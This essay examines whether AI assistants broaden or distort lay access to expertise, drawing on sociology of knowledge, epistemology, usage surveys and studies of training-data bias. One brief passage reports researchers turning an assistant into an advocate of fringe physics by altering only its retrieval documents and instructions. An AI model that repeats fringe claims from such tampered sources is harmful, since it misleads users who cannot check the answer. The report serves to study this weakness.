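# Do AI assistants widen access to expert knowledge or distort it?

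## What expertise is and what it would mean to share it

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary conversation. People ask assistants questions they would once have taken to a doctor, lawyer or accountant, or not asked at all, such as whether a rash needs attention, whether a contract clause binds them, or what a pension statement means. Advocates hope that assistants will give everyone access to knowledge that has mostly belonged to specialists and those who can pay them. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026), by a team that the sociologist Harry Collins assembled, disputes a political version of this hope, in which citizens use assistants to fill gaps in their understanding of science and so make informed democratic choices on technical matters. Who is right depends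 both on how assistants behave and on what expertise is, since some of it may be impossible to convey in a written answer.

### How an assistant is made

Every AI assistant is built on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, describes how such networks learn. The network produces an output, a correction marks the better outputs, and the network's internal weights shift to make similar outputs more likely. This repeats until the network performs well. For an LLM, the output is a prediction of the next fragment of text, and the text itself supplies the correction.

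A model at this stage continues whatever text it receives, which may not answer a question. Developers therefore have people rate sample answers, then train the model further to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Collins calls this retrospective socialisation, because humans correct from outside what a child would have absorbed at home. Many assistants also use retrieval, in which software fetches documents when a question arrives and the model writes its answer from them. Collins and colleagues turned an assistant into an advocate of fringe physics by changing only the document collection and the instructions for using it.

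### What experts know

Collins and Evans began a classification of expertise in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). Its later versions start with ubiquitous expertise, the skills everyone acquires by growing up in a society, such as speaking its language or knowing what it counts as dirty. A reviewer in American Scientist complained that this stretches the word "expertise" to cover ordinary competence, which seems fair as a point about usage. The category is still useful here because ubiquitous expertise is the only kind most people can apply to a specialist's answer.

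Above it are grades of book knowledge. The lowest is "beer-mat" knowledge, which is enough for a pub quiz, according to Physics World's *Spot the physicist*. It does not enable anyone to do anything. The reading notes *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009) give the example that knowing the rule for the bishop does not make someone a chess player. Even a person who reads the original research papers may not know which of them matter to the field.

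Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, such as running an experiment, performing an operation or arguing a case. Interactional expertise is fluency in the language of a field without the ability to practise it. People gain it by talking with practitioners over a long period. Collins, who is not a physicist, spent decades among gravitational-wave scientists and, according to Cardiff University's *Key Concepts*, passed as one of them in a question-and-answer test. In a similar test, judges could not tell a colour-blind person from one with normal colour vision, even though they knew that one of the two was colour-blind. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, conjecture that a purely interactional expert could, in principle, match a practitioner in any test that involves language alone. They call the conjecture bold and allow that it may be wrong.

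Collins does not think this favours LLMs, which have learned from language and never practised anything, because of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and contact with practitioners and find hard to put into words. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) illustrates this with an early type of gas laser. Scientists who worked from the circuit diagram naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. Those who had spent time with a group that had a working laser copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the top electrode. That kept one electrical lead short, and the laser might then work. Builders could succeed this way without understanding why the lead's length mattered, and the explanation appeared in the written literature later.

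Tacit knowledge also governs what experts ignore. Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university physics professor that attacked their standard method. One respondent granted that "this man knows how to write a scientific paper", but none of them chose to study it further. They explained that they had never heard of the journal or the author, and had not come across this or any similar article by him. They also said that he had little record of achievement, the citations ran in a closed circle, the style was subtly off, and the argument belonged to a tired tradition of attacks on relativity. Collins added that their training had directed their attention elsewhere long before the paper arrived. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn nearly all of this tacit knowledge in conversation within small groups, where no LLM is present.

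That probably matters less to a member of the public than to a physicist. Several of the eight reasons leave traces in writing, and Collins and Thorne concede that a model might arrive at similar criteria from text alone. All 18 models they asked whether vaccines cause autism rejected the link. Collins and colleagues also accept that mainstream views dominate the internet in technical fields, so models mostly reproduce them. Most lay questions concern settled matters like these. The argument has more force where practitioners know something that nobody has written down, which happens in everyday work as well as at the frontier of physics. Staff at a local office may know which form is really needed, and a nurse may have learned which symptom to worry about on a particular ward.

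*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that LLMs can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it, which consists of rules that a system represents implicitly and that causally affect its behaviour. This doesn't contradict Collins, because a model could have a great deal of that knowledge and still lack what the physicists learned from each other.

Collins's view conflicts with that of the philosopher Alvin Goldman. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) defines an expert as someone with a substantial body of true beliefs in a domain and the skill to apply them to new questions. He does not require membership of a community. If we set aside whether an assistant has beliefs and look only at its answers, it could meet this standard in one field and miss it in another, and tests could settle which. For Collins, good answers to written questions about settled matters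 would not be enough. Goldman's definition is more useful to someone who needs an answer soon, but Collins adds a prediction about where the answers will be weak.

### Relying on people one cannot check

Everyone depends on experts, however they are defined. Hardwig (1985) begins *Epistemic Dependence* by listing things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because its carburettor needs rebuilding. He could obtain the evidence for some of these beliefs but not all. A layperson typically has not carried out the relevant inquiry and could not do so, cannot assess its results, and may not understand them. Hardwig argues that the layperson's belief can still be rational. If B has good reasons to think that A has good reasons to believe something, then B has a good reason to believe it too, although B's reason is not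 itself evidence for the claim. He dismisses the ideal of always thinking for oneself as romantic, because a person who followed it on every subject would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

The argument requires that the chain of deference end with somebody who has the evidence, and that B have grounds for thinking that A did the inquiry. A cardiologist's training and practice give a patient those grounds. An assistant's answer may come from a cardiologist's inquiry, but it may also be a hallucination, a plausible falsehood with no inquiry behind it, and the two can look alike. Retrieval helps in principle, because it lets the reader trace an answer to its source.

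Goldman objects that Hardwig makes laypeople's trust in experts look blinder than it has to be. He asks how a novice could justifiably prefer one of two disagreeing experts, and finds five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records. Each has limits. Arguments rest largely on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot assess. Still, if one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the novice has some indication of who knows more. Quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

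Fluency is thus a weak sign of expertise even in people, and assistants are fluent on every subject. Goldman points out that a rumour gains no credibility when a second and a third person repeat it, provided that none of them has independent access to the facts. A user who puts one question to three assistants should be just as cautious about their agreement, since their makers may have trained them on much the same text. Track records look more promising, but a novice can compile one only from questions whose answers eventually become clear to non-specialists.

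### What "democratise" can mean

People who say that assistants democratise expertise may mean any of three different things: that more people get expert answers, that more people can act competently, or that more people can judge expert claims and contribute to them.

Suppose a tenant receives an eviction notice and sends a photograph of it to an AI assistant. The assistant correctly explains that, where she lives, the notice does not require her to leave, the landlord must still go to court, and she has fourteen days to file a reply. She now has an expert answer, which is a real gain if she could not have afforded a lawyer.

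To act on the answer, the tenant still has to find the right form, collect proof of the rent she paid, decide whether the broken boiler is worth mentioning, and speak at a hearing. A housing adviser who attends that court every week would know what its judges ask first. The tenant may do all of this well, or she may put the notice in a drawer because she is frightened. The answer also hasn't made her able to judge claims about housing law. If the landlord's agent tells her that the assistant got it wrong, she faces Goldman's problem of choosing between two confident sources with little basis for the choice.

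Lay people can sometimes judge expert claims. Cardiff University's glossary uses "discrimination" for such judgements when they rest on everyday social experience. *Defending Expertise*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of the tobacco industry, where people needed no special knowledge to see that the industry's funding distorted research on smoking. Occasionally lay people can also contribute knowledge. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, scientists treated the contamination of sheep in Cumbria, in north-west England, as a matter of isotopes, soils and vegetation. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) argue in *Expertise revisited II* that this left out the relevant expertise of the farmers, who had learned from farming how sheep live on those hills. It does not follow that lay people in general are experts, a view that Cardiff University rejects and calls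 the "folk-wisdom view".

Collins, Evans and Weinel also distinguish expertise from political rights. Citizens may set priorities and decline expert advice because they have a stake in the result, but they need relevant knowledge or experience to have a say in what the facts are. The tenant may therefore vote for stronger protection from eviction even if she doesn't understand the procedure, and an assistant doesn't affect that right.

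### What "distort" can mean, and compared with what

An assistant could mislead the tenant by telling her something false, for instance that she must be out by the weekend. It could also give her an accurate but unrepresentative answer that leaves out her most useful defence, perhaps because the model learned from more guides for landlords than for tenants. Or the answer might be sound, but she might read "you do not have to leave yet" as permission to ignore the notice, or disbelieve it and move out. Better factual accuracy would prevent the false answer but would not stop her from misreading a sound one.

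Expert knowledge passes through several steps before it can help the tenant. Practitioners write down part of what they know, and a model learns from part of that record. Its answers in a conversation depend on what the tenant thinks to ask and which facts she mentions. She forms a belief from those answers, and then she acts on it or fails to. Tacit knowledge is lost at the first step, before any computer is involved, and fear or lack of time can keep her from acting even if the earlier steps went well.

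Some invented figures show how the losses add up. Suppose the tenant supplies the facts that matter in 80 cases out of 100, and the assistant answers correctly in 95 per cent of those. Suppose also that she understands and believes 85 per cent of the correct answers, and follows through on 70 per cent of the ones she believes. She then follows through on a correct answer in about 45 cases out of 100. If the assistant never erred, the figure would rise only to about 48. We can therefore learn rather little about what happens to the people who ask from test scores that measure only the answers.

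Even the 45 can't be interpreted without knowing what she would have done otherwise. She might have searched the web, asked a friend, consulted a professional or done nothing, and each of these can also fail. The assistant's uplift is its improvement over her usual alternative, and it can be negative. Hardwig comes close to this standard when he remarks that a layperson who defers to a lesser expert instead of a greater one still does better than by relying on her own opinion. If the assistant counts as a lesser expert on housing law, a tenant with nobody else to ask should listen to it. Hardwig's remark doesn't justify relying on the assistant when the tenant could have consulted a greater expert.

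Suppose 30 in 100 tenants would find the right step by searching and asking friends, and 75 in 100 would find it with a housing adviser. With the assistant, 45 in 100 find it. That is 15 more per 100 among tenants who would otherwise have searched, and 30 fewer per 100 among those who would otherwise have seen the adviser. If one tenant in ten gives up the adviser for the assistant, considerably more tenants find the right step overall. If more than a third do, fewer find it, even though the assistant is just as accurate.

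## The argument for wider access, and who uses assistants

How many tenants give up an adviser, and how many had nobody to ask, depends on who uses assistants and why. People who expect assistants to do far more good than harm usually reason along these lines:

- Expert advice is scarce and expensive, and many people who need it go without.
- An assistant gives advice at almost no cost, at any hour, in plain language and about the user's own case.
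- Many of the people who ask would otherwise have used a poor source or none.
- An imperfect answer is better than a poor source or none.

If all of this is true, assistants can make mistakes regularly and still leave a great many people better off.

### How scarce advice is

Many people struggle to get or afford expert help. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 4.5 billion people, more than half the world's population, lacked full coverage of essential health services. In the United States, the Legal Services Corporation, which Congress created to fund civil legal aid, reported in 2022 that people on low incomes got inadequate or no legal help for 92 per cent of their substantial civil legal problems. TechTarget reports that research by the Urban Institute and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation found that nearly half of working-age Americans struggled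 to afford health care in 2025.

However, these figures count unmet need for services, and advice is only part of a service. An assistant can explain a test result or draft a letter, but a person without a doctor may need a blood test or an operation, and a tenant without a lawyer may need somebody to speak for her at the hearing. The 92 per cent figure doesn't measure how many of those legal problems a good explanation would have solved.

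Cost also leads fewer people to use assistants than the shortage might suggest. In March 2026, KFF, a US health policy research organisation, asked people why they had used AI for health information. Speed was a major reason for 65 per cent, the cost of seeing a provider for 19 per cent, and the lack of a regular provider for 18 per cent. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that 22 per cent of all US adults, or about two thirds of those who use chatbots for health, said they did so to get information at little or no cost, but many people who can afford a doctor also like free information.

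### What an assistant adds

The claims about price and opening hours are the best supported. Anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use a free version of ChatGPT. PBS's *Why so Americans are using AI for health guidance* describes a survey in which about 4 in 10 users wanted help outside business hours. Roughly 2 in 10 said they had felt dismissed by a provider, and a similar share were too embarrassed to talk to a person. An assistant can be useful to these people even if they have a good doctor.

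Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) indirectly measures how plainly its assistant, Claude, answers people. A classifier estimated how many years of education a reader would need to understand each user's prompt and each answer. Claude's answers were rated about one year above the prompts on average, and the two levels rose and fell together. So people who write simply tend to get simpler answers, which should help them understand. But Anthropic (2026) concluded from a similar pattern in its January data that countries with more educated populations may be better placed to benefit from AI. That is a conjecture, because a simply worded answer can be as good as a complicated one. Still, someone who knows which details matter will probably get more out of the exchange.

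The claim that assistants tailor their answers to each person's case is weaker than it looks. Tailoring matters a good deal because a leaflet is also cheap and easy to understand. Pew Research Center found that most Americans who get health information from chatbots don't rate it as highly personalised or highly accurate, although many call it very convenient and easy to understand. Some users may hold back details the assistant needs. In Pew's June survey, 26 per cent of those who use chatbots for health were uncomfortable sharing personal health information with one.

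### What people would otherwise have done

In the United States, most people who use an assistant for health also have other sources. Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* reports a Pew survey in which 85 per cent of adults got health information from providers at least sometimes, 60 per cent from major health websites and 22 per cent from AI chatbots. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that more than half of recent users told Gallup they research health questions with AI before or after seeing a doctor. Because these users consult AI in addition to a doctor, the fair comparison is between a doctor's visit with AI research and one without it.

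Others do use it in place of a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* cites a KFF poll in which about 42 per cent of people who had used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a professional. That number is hard to interpret because it includes people with a mild cold who rightly stayed at home, people who could not have seen a doctor anyway, and people who needed a doctor and would have gone if the assistant had not reassured them. Only the last group was worse off for using AI. That group may be large enough to matter, since 41 per cent of users in KFF's polling said a major reason for consulting AI was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

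Only a minority of American users, therefore, lack a decent alternative. Many more people probably lack one in countries with few doctors, though records of what people typed cannot show whom they would have asked instead.

### When an imperfect answer is good enough

Whether acting on an imperfect answer is better than what the person would have done without it depends on the stakes as well as the error rate. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right, *g* how much a right answer improves the outcome, and *h* how much a wrong answer worsens it. Acting on the answer helps on average if *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*, that is, if *p* is greater than *h*/(*g* + *h*).

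If a tenant would otherwise have ignored an eviction notice and lost by default, a right answer may save her home and a wrong one does her little further harm. If the gain from a right answer, *g*, is 9 and the harm from a wrong one, *h*, is 1, she benefits on average from any assistant that is right more than 10 per cent of the time. A man with chest pain who would otherwise have gone to hospital saves an afternoon if the assistant correctly tells him the pain is harmless, but a wrong answer may kill him if the pain is serious. With *g* at 1 and *h* at 99, the assistant must be right more than 99 per cent of the time for him to benefit on average. An assistant that is right 95 per cent of the time is therefore a great help to the tenant and a danger to the man, entirely because of what each would have done without it.

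### Autor's argument for workers with some training

The labour economist David Autor makes a different case, in which the public benefits indirectly because more workers can do what elite experts do. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) argues that computers made economic hierarchies steeper, although enthusiasts had expected them to flatten hierarchies by giving everyone information. In his account, information is only an input to decisions, and decisions about a treatment plan or a legal brief stayed with the people who had the judgement to make them. Easier access to information made those people more productive and better paid, while computers took over much of the clerical and production work that had supported people without degrees.

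Autor thinks AI could reverse this because it learns from examples and can support judgement as well as supply facts. With its guidance, a worker who has foundational training could make some decisions now left to doctors, lawyers or software engineers. Autor believes AI is good at acquiring tacit knowledge, but he mostly means skills such as recognising a face, not what Collins's physicists learned from each other.

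Autor's best precedent, which doesn't involve AI, is the growth of nurse practitioners in the United States. They are registered nurses with an additional master's degree who diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, as only physicians once could. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor credits this mainly to new training programmes, a certification system, and changes to medical practice rules that nurses and their allies won against the physicians' lobby. Electronic patient records helped, but they would have achieved little if the law had still reserved diagnosis and prescribing for physicians.

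Autor does not extend the argument to people with no training. He imagines replacing the fuse box in his nineteenth-century house by following a YouTube video. His fuse box turns out to differ slightly from the one in the video, and he risks a shock or a fire. An electrician could have used the same video safely. The analogy somewhat understates what assistants can do, because an assistant, unlike a video, can respond to a photograph of the actual fuse box. But the amateur still has to notice that something looks wrong and stop to ask, which takes a little of the expertise he lacks.

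Autor calls the thesis "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible". It has some support from experiments in which AI tools helped novice workers more than experienced ones. He also cites an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' diagnoses, although the AI was at least as accurate as nearly two thirds of them. The radiologists often overrode the AI when its predictions were confident and deferred to it when they were uncertain, so even highly trained people may need to learn how to use such a tool.

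### When lower barriers devalue skill

If more people can do a skilled job, those who already do it may earn less. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, explain when this happens. They begin with accounting clerks and inventory clerks, whose jobs computers seemed likely to eliminate 40 years ago. Since then, accounting clerks' wages have risen by 39 per cent while their employment has fallen by 32 per cent. Inventory clerks' wages have fallen by 13 per cent and their employment has grown by 175 per cent.

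The difference comes from which tasks the machines took over. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic and left the difficult reconciliations, so fewer people qualified for the job and those who did could command higher pay. Scanners and stock systems took over the tracking and pricing calculations that had required training, and left counting and shelving. Many more people could then do the work, which held wages down. Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measure the expertise a task requires by how specialised the words used to describe it are. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18 per cent, and they fell in proportion when the requirement fell.

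Applied to medicine, the framework implies that AI able to diagnose complex conditions would lower doctors' wages, and would raise those of nurse practitioners and physician assistants if regulators let them take on the work. Patients in rural areas that cannot attract specialists could gain most. In a January 2026 interview excerpted by Conversable Economist, Autor said he worries about experts' skills losing value, not about a shortage of jobs, because people rarely move from one expert occupation to another in mid-career.

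The framework also implies that assistants could make legal advice easier for tenants to get but representation harder. Suppose assistants take over the simple part of housing lawyers' work, such as standard letters, and leave them the contested hearings. As with accounting clerks, fewer people would then be qualified for the job, and each would be paid more. The tenant would get her letter free but might have to pay more than before for a lawyer at the hearing.

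### Who uses assistants

Most use of assistants is not by trained workers in Autor's sense. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI's economists and academic co-authors, found that about 10 per cent of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, and that the share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53 per cent to more than 70 per cent. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of conversations. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the number of users had passed 1 billion by August 2026, and asking for information or clarification was still the largest category of use outside work.

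*Americans and AI 2026*, another Pew study (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of US adults used a chatbot in February 2026. Among those who did not, six in ten said lack of interest was a major reason. Fewer than a third said not knowing how was a major reason, though a majority said it was at least a minor one. Many of them see AI answers anyway, since six in ten adults read the AI summaries above search results.

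Use for health rises with income and education and falls with age. Pew Research Center found these shares of US adults using chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons in June 2026:

| Group | Use chatbots for health |
|---|---|
| Upper income | 48% |
| Middle income | 33% |
| Lower income | 28% |
| Four-year college degree or more | 44% |
| Some college | 34% |
| High school or less | 23% |
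| Aged 18–29 | 44% |
| Aged 30–49 | 40% |
| Aged 50–64 | 32% |
| Aged 65 and over | 17% |

Older people, who on the whole need the most medical care, use chatbots for it least. This is awkward for the access argument, which expects people with the least access to experts to benefit most. But in KFF polling, 30 per cent of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health information, against 14 per cent of those with insurance, and people on lower incomes more often cited trouble affording or reaching care. So some of the people whom the health system fails do use assistants, but a larger proportion of the well-served do.

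Early users of ChatGPT were mostly men. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that by June 2026 people with typically female names accounted for most use worldwide, although use remained heavily male in some countries, including Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali. OpenAI infers sex from names, which is a rough method. Women may also pass on more of the benefit to others, such as children and parents, whom counts of users leave out. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that women asked on behalf of a dependant more often than men in three of the four countries.

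### Rich and poor countries, free and paid versions

OpenAI's and Anthropic's data seem to conflict on whether poorer countries are catching up. OpenAI reports the fastest relative growth in less developed countries, while Anthropic saw no sign between August and November 2025 that countries with low use of Claude were closing the gap. An earlier Anthropic report found that use was 4.6 times what population would predict in Singapore and 0.2 times in Nigeria. Three months is a short period, and Claude's users do far more programming than the general public. But relative growth can also mislead. If use rises from 1 person in 100 to 4 in a poor country and from 20 to 40 in a rich one, it has quadrupled in the poor country and only doubled in the rich one, yet the gap has widened from 19 people per 100 to 36. OpenAI's later figures on messages per person are better evidence of catching up, since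 countries in Latin America and Africa rose in the rankings in the second quarter of 2026. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, adoption grew disproportionately in countries with a GDP of $10,000 to $40,000 per person, a range that excludes the poorest countries.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a second study called *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected the complete chat histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use made up 55 to 64 per cent of conversations in each country. The participants did paid online piecework and were mostly young, so they don't represent their countries' populations, least of all people who have never used a computer.

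In an earlier draft, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that almost all the ChatGPT Plus subscribers in these histories, who paid $20 a month, were in India, with almost none in Nigeria or Pakistan. Most users also stayed with the platform's default model. Claude's users are richer on average, but Anthropic reports that Opus, one of its most capable models, served only 10 per cent of conversations in its chat and office products, compared with 54 per cent of sessions in its programming tool. Many lay questions therefore go to weaker models than the ones that set records on tests. That may not matter for a question about a common medicine, which a weaker model can answer well, but it could matter for a complicated dispute over benefits.

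### Medical, legal and money questions

Over 5 per cent of ChatGPT messages concern health, and about a quarter of weekly users ask about it each week, according to OpenAI figures in eMarketer's *1 in 4 regular ChatGPT users submit prompts about healthcare weekly*. In the four-country data, health's share of conversations ranged from 5.4 per cent in Pakistan to 11.6 per cent in Brazil. General health information was the largest category in all four countries, at 28 to 49 per cent of health conversations, while questions about symptoms or a particular condition made up roughly a third. Many people therefore use an assistant as they would an encyclopaedia, and a smaller but substantial group use it more as they would a doctor.

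Legal questions are harder to count because OpenAI's classification, which most of these studies reuse, has no separate category for them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that its "Seeking Information" category holds anything from symptoms to celebrity trivia to legal clarifications. There are figures for some related topics. Users send ChatGPT nearly 2 million messages a week about health insurance, including claims and billing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*. Tax questions to Claude in the United States were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Medical questions and requests for investment advice rise at weekends, when most surgeries and offices are closed. That timing fits the claim that people turn to assistants when experts are unavailable,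 though people also have more free time then.

### Why success stories are weak evidence

Accounts of assistants that spotted a rare disease or won back a deposit are common, and many are surely true. But they are weak evidence of how often assistants help, because people who were helped are much more likely to share their experience. Suppose 1,000 people take a dispute to an assistant, which helps 300, makes no difference to 600 and harms 100. If one in ten of those helped and one in a hundred of those harmed describe the experience online, readers will find 30 good accounts and one bad one, even though the assistant helped only three people for each person it harmed.

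People who were harmed may also stay silent because they do not know they were harmed. A tenant who missed a deadline because of a wrong answer may blame the court, and someone who recovered after following good advice cannot tell whether she would have recovered anyway. This limits what satisfaction surveys can show. In a Pew Research Center survey, 95 per cent of Americans who use chatbots for health said the information was at least somewhat helpful, but few of them could check it, and people who found it useless have probably stopped asking. Anthropic's survey of Claude users found that those who delegate the most to Claude were the most optimistic about work. The analysis left out anyone with fewer than five recent sessions, and Anthropic says the sample does not represent the general population.

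Comparisons between users and non-users are biased because people choose whether to use an assistant. Pew found that 60 per cent of adults who felt more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21 per cent of those who felt more concerned. Users are also younger, richer and better educated, and would probably have had better health and fewer unresolved legal problems even without an assistant. The comparison would wrongly attribute these advantages to the assistant. For mental health the bias may run the other way, because uninsured people use AI more, and some of them turn to it when they are already in difficulty. An assistant that helped them could still appear to do harm. Researchers can remove both biases by randomly assigning people to the assistant or the usual alternative, so that the two groups differ only by chance at the start.

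## How the choice of training text shapes answers

Success stories about assistants mislead because people who got help are more likely to tell them. The text that models learn from has the same problem. Only some people write, only some of their writing reaches the open web rather than staying in filing cabinets or behind paywalls, and developers keep only part of what they collect. If the remaining text differs systematically from what is known or true, it has selection bias, and a model can pass that bias on even if it reports every source accurately.

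Readers can catch a hallucination by checking other sources. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of an answer that names Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, a mistake that anyone who looks up the novel will find. With selection bias, the sources match the model's answer, so checking them only makes the reader more confident. The two faults overlap, however. Alansari and Luqman list biased training data among the causes of hallucination, and a model trained on very little text about a subject is more likely to make something up.

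### A treatment that seems to work 83 per cent of the time

Suppose a treatment succeeds in 50 patients out of 100, and doctors write up half of the successes and a tenth of the failures. The published cases are then 25 successes and 5 failures, a success rate of 83 per cent. An assistant that learned from all 30 cases and remembered them accurately would still tell a patient that the treatment works 83 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 50 per cent.

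This kind of selection multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of the two reporting rates, here 0.5 divided by 0.1, or 5, so odds of 1:1 become 5:1. If the treatment worked for only 20 patients in 100, the odds would rise from 1:4 to 5:4, and it would seem to work 56 per cent of the time. More cases don't help, because at the original odds of 1:1, 10,000 patients would produce 2,500 published successes and 500 published failures, which is still 83 per cent success. No one can recover the true rate from the published cases alone, because the correction depends on how many cases went unpublished.

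Later selection can increase the distortion. If web pages about successes are also twice as likely as pages about failures to enter a training set, the odds of success to failure in the training text rise to 10 to 1, a success rate of 91 per cent.

### Six points at which text drops out

The text available for training depends first on who writes. Clinics that sell a treatment usually have more reason to describe it at length than patients who gave up on it after a month. Much of what practitioners know is tacit and never gets written down. Publication filters the text further, because editors tend to prefer studies that find an effect to studies that don't.

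Developers can train a model only on text they can obtain. Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied web pages since 2007, supplies a large part of the training text for many models. It cannot copy a hospital's internal guidelines or advice given over the telephone, and developers generally have to license text that is behind a paywall.

Filters then remove much of what the crawler found. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) describe several well-known training sets, including C4, a filtered English extract from Common Crawl, and OpenWebText. OpenWebText consists of pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, so its contents depended on their tastes. Developers may also repeat sources they trust, such as Wikipedia, during training to give them extra weight.

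Fifth, the training that turns a model into an assistant, in which human raters reward some answers over others, can hide things the model has learned. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to list facts about 100 people, and it returned an empty list for 32 of them. For every other kind of subject, such as places or animals, it did so for at most 16 in 100. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training made the model less likely to give facts about people. That may well be a sensible policy, but it still selects which facts users receive.

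Finally, if the assistant uses retrieval, the search software decides which documents the model sees when it writes the answer.

### Facts that appear rarely

How often a fact appears in the training text affects whether a model learns it. Kandpal and colleagues measured this with quiz questions. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence, and they compared these counts with the model's accuracy. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when the count was about ten, and more than 55 per cent when it was about 10,000. The counts are rough, since when the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, only a third of the documents contained the answer and another 27 per cent contained something useful.

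Questions about rare facts might just be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that many documents had originally supported, which is good evidence that the documents made the difference. Accuracy on rare facts could not fall much, because the first model had already done very badly on them.

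Newer models know a great deal more than BLOOM, but obscure subjects still give them trouble. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, asked GPT-5 and two much smaller models to write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. They sorted the subjects by how many people had read the English Wikipedia article, and software checked each claim against that article. For GPT-5, the software found support for these shares of claims:

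| Subject | Best known | Middling | Obscure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 74% | 63% | 50% |
| Natural disasters | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Car models | 77% | 72% | 63% |

The true drop may be smaller, because an article on an obscure river tends to be short and so is less likely to support a correct claim. When the researchers gave the checking software extra Wikipedia pages, the gap between the best-known and the obscure subjects shrank by nearly half, but mainly because scores for the well-known subjects fell, which suggests that the extra pages caused checking errors. River lengths are a cleaner test because each is a single number. GPT-5's typical error was 51 kilometres for the best-known rivers and 99 for the obscure ones, even though obscure rivers are generally shorter.

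The same pattern appears in medicine. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that when Linardon and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it invented 6 per cent of its references on major depression and 28 to 29 per cent of those on less familiar disorders, such as body dysmorphic disorder.

A model can also omit an obscure fact instead of getting it wrong, which is harder for a reader to notice. In September and October 2026, Giordano and Razniewski asked 20 models for all the facts they could give about 500 random subjects from Wikipedia. They compared the answers with facts extracted from Wikipedia and other web pages. No model produced more than 35 per cent of those facts, although up to 93 per cent of a model's claims were supported. GPT-5.4 produced less about obscure subjects than about famous ones, but was about as accurate on both.

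The 35 per cent figure understates what models have learned, because the instructions suggested five or ten facts for a little-known subject, while the reference lists averaged 110. Still, when the researchers asked GPT-5.4 for far more facts, the share of the reference list it produced rose only from about 21 to 27 per cent.

The tenant's notice period could easily be one of these rare facts. Thousands of pages explain eviction in New York or London, but perhaps only a handful cover a small territory with its own housing law. An assistant may give her the rule for the wrong place, or give the right general advice but leave out a local exception that would have protected her.

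### Languages, places and customs

English accounts for roughly two fifths of the pages in Common Crawl, though only about one person in twenty speaks it as a first language. Wikipedia is also uneven. Of the rivers that Braslavski and colleagues collected, 17,783 had an English article longer than a stub, and 2,984 had a Chinese one.

Depending on the subject, the checking software found support for 38 to 42 per cent of GPT-5's claims in Chinese and 55 to 67 per cent in English. Much of that difference may come from the checking. On a test set translated from English, the software marked the Chinese text about 8 points lower than human judges had marked the original. Chinese Wikipedia also has less material to confirm true claims. But the researchers asked in Chinese only about subjects that had a Chinese article, and those tend to be better known, which should have raised the Chinese scores.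 GPT-5 is probably less accurate in Chinese, but it is hard to say by how much.

There was no clear pattern by continent. GPT-5's claims about African rivers were supported more often than its claims about European rivers, but less often than its claims about American ones. But a test like this covers only what somebody has recorded. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, yet only 88 of the 3,706 natural disasters with an English Wikipedia article, or about 2 per cent, had a location there. (Well over a third had no location, mostly hurricanes that formed at sea.) A model could answer every question about those 88 correctly and still have no information about a flood that nobody described in English. Comparisons of accuracy between countries leave out such floods.

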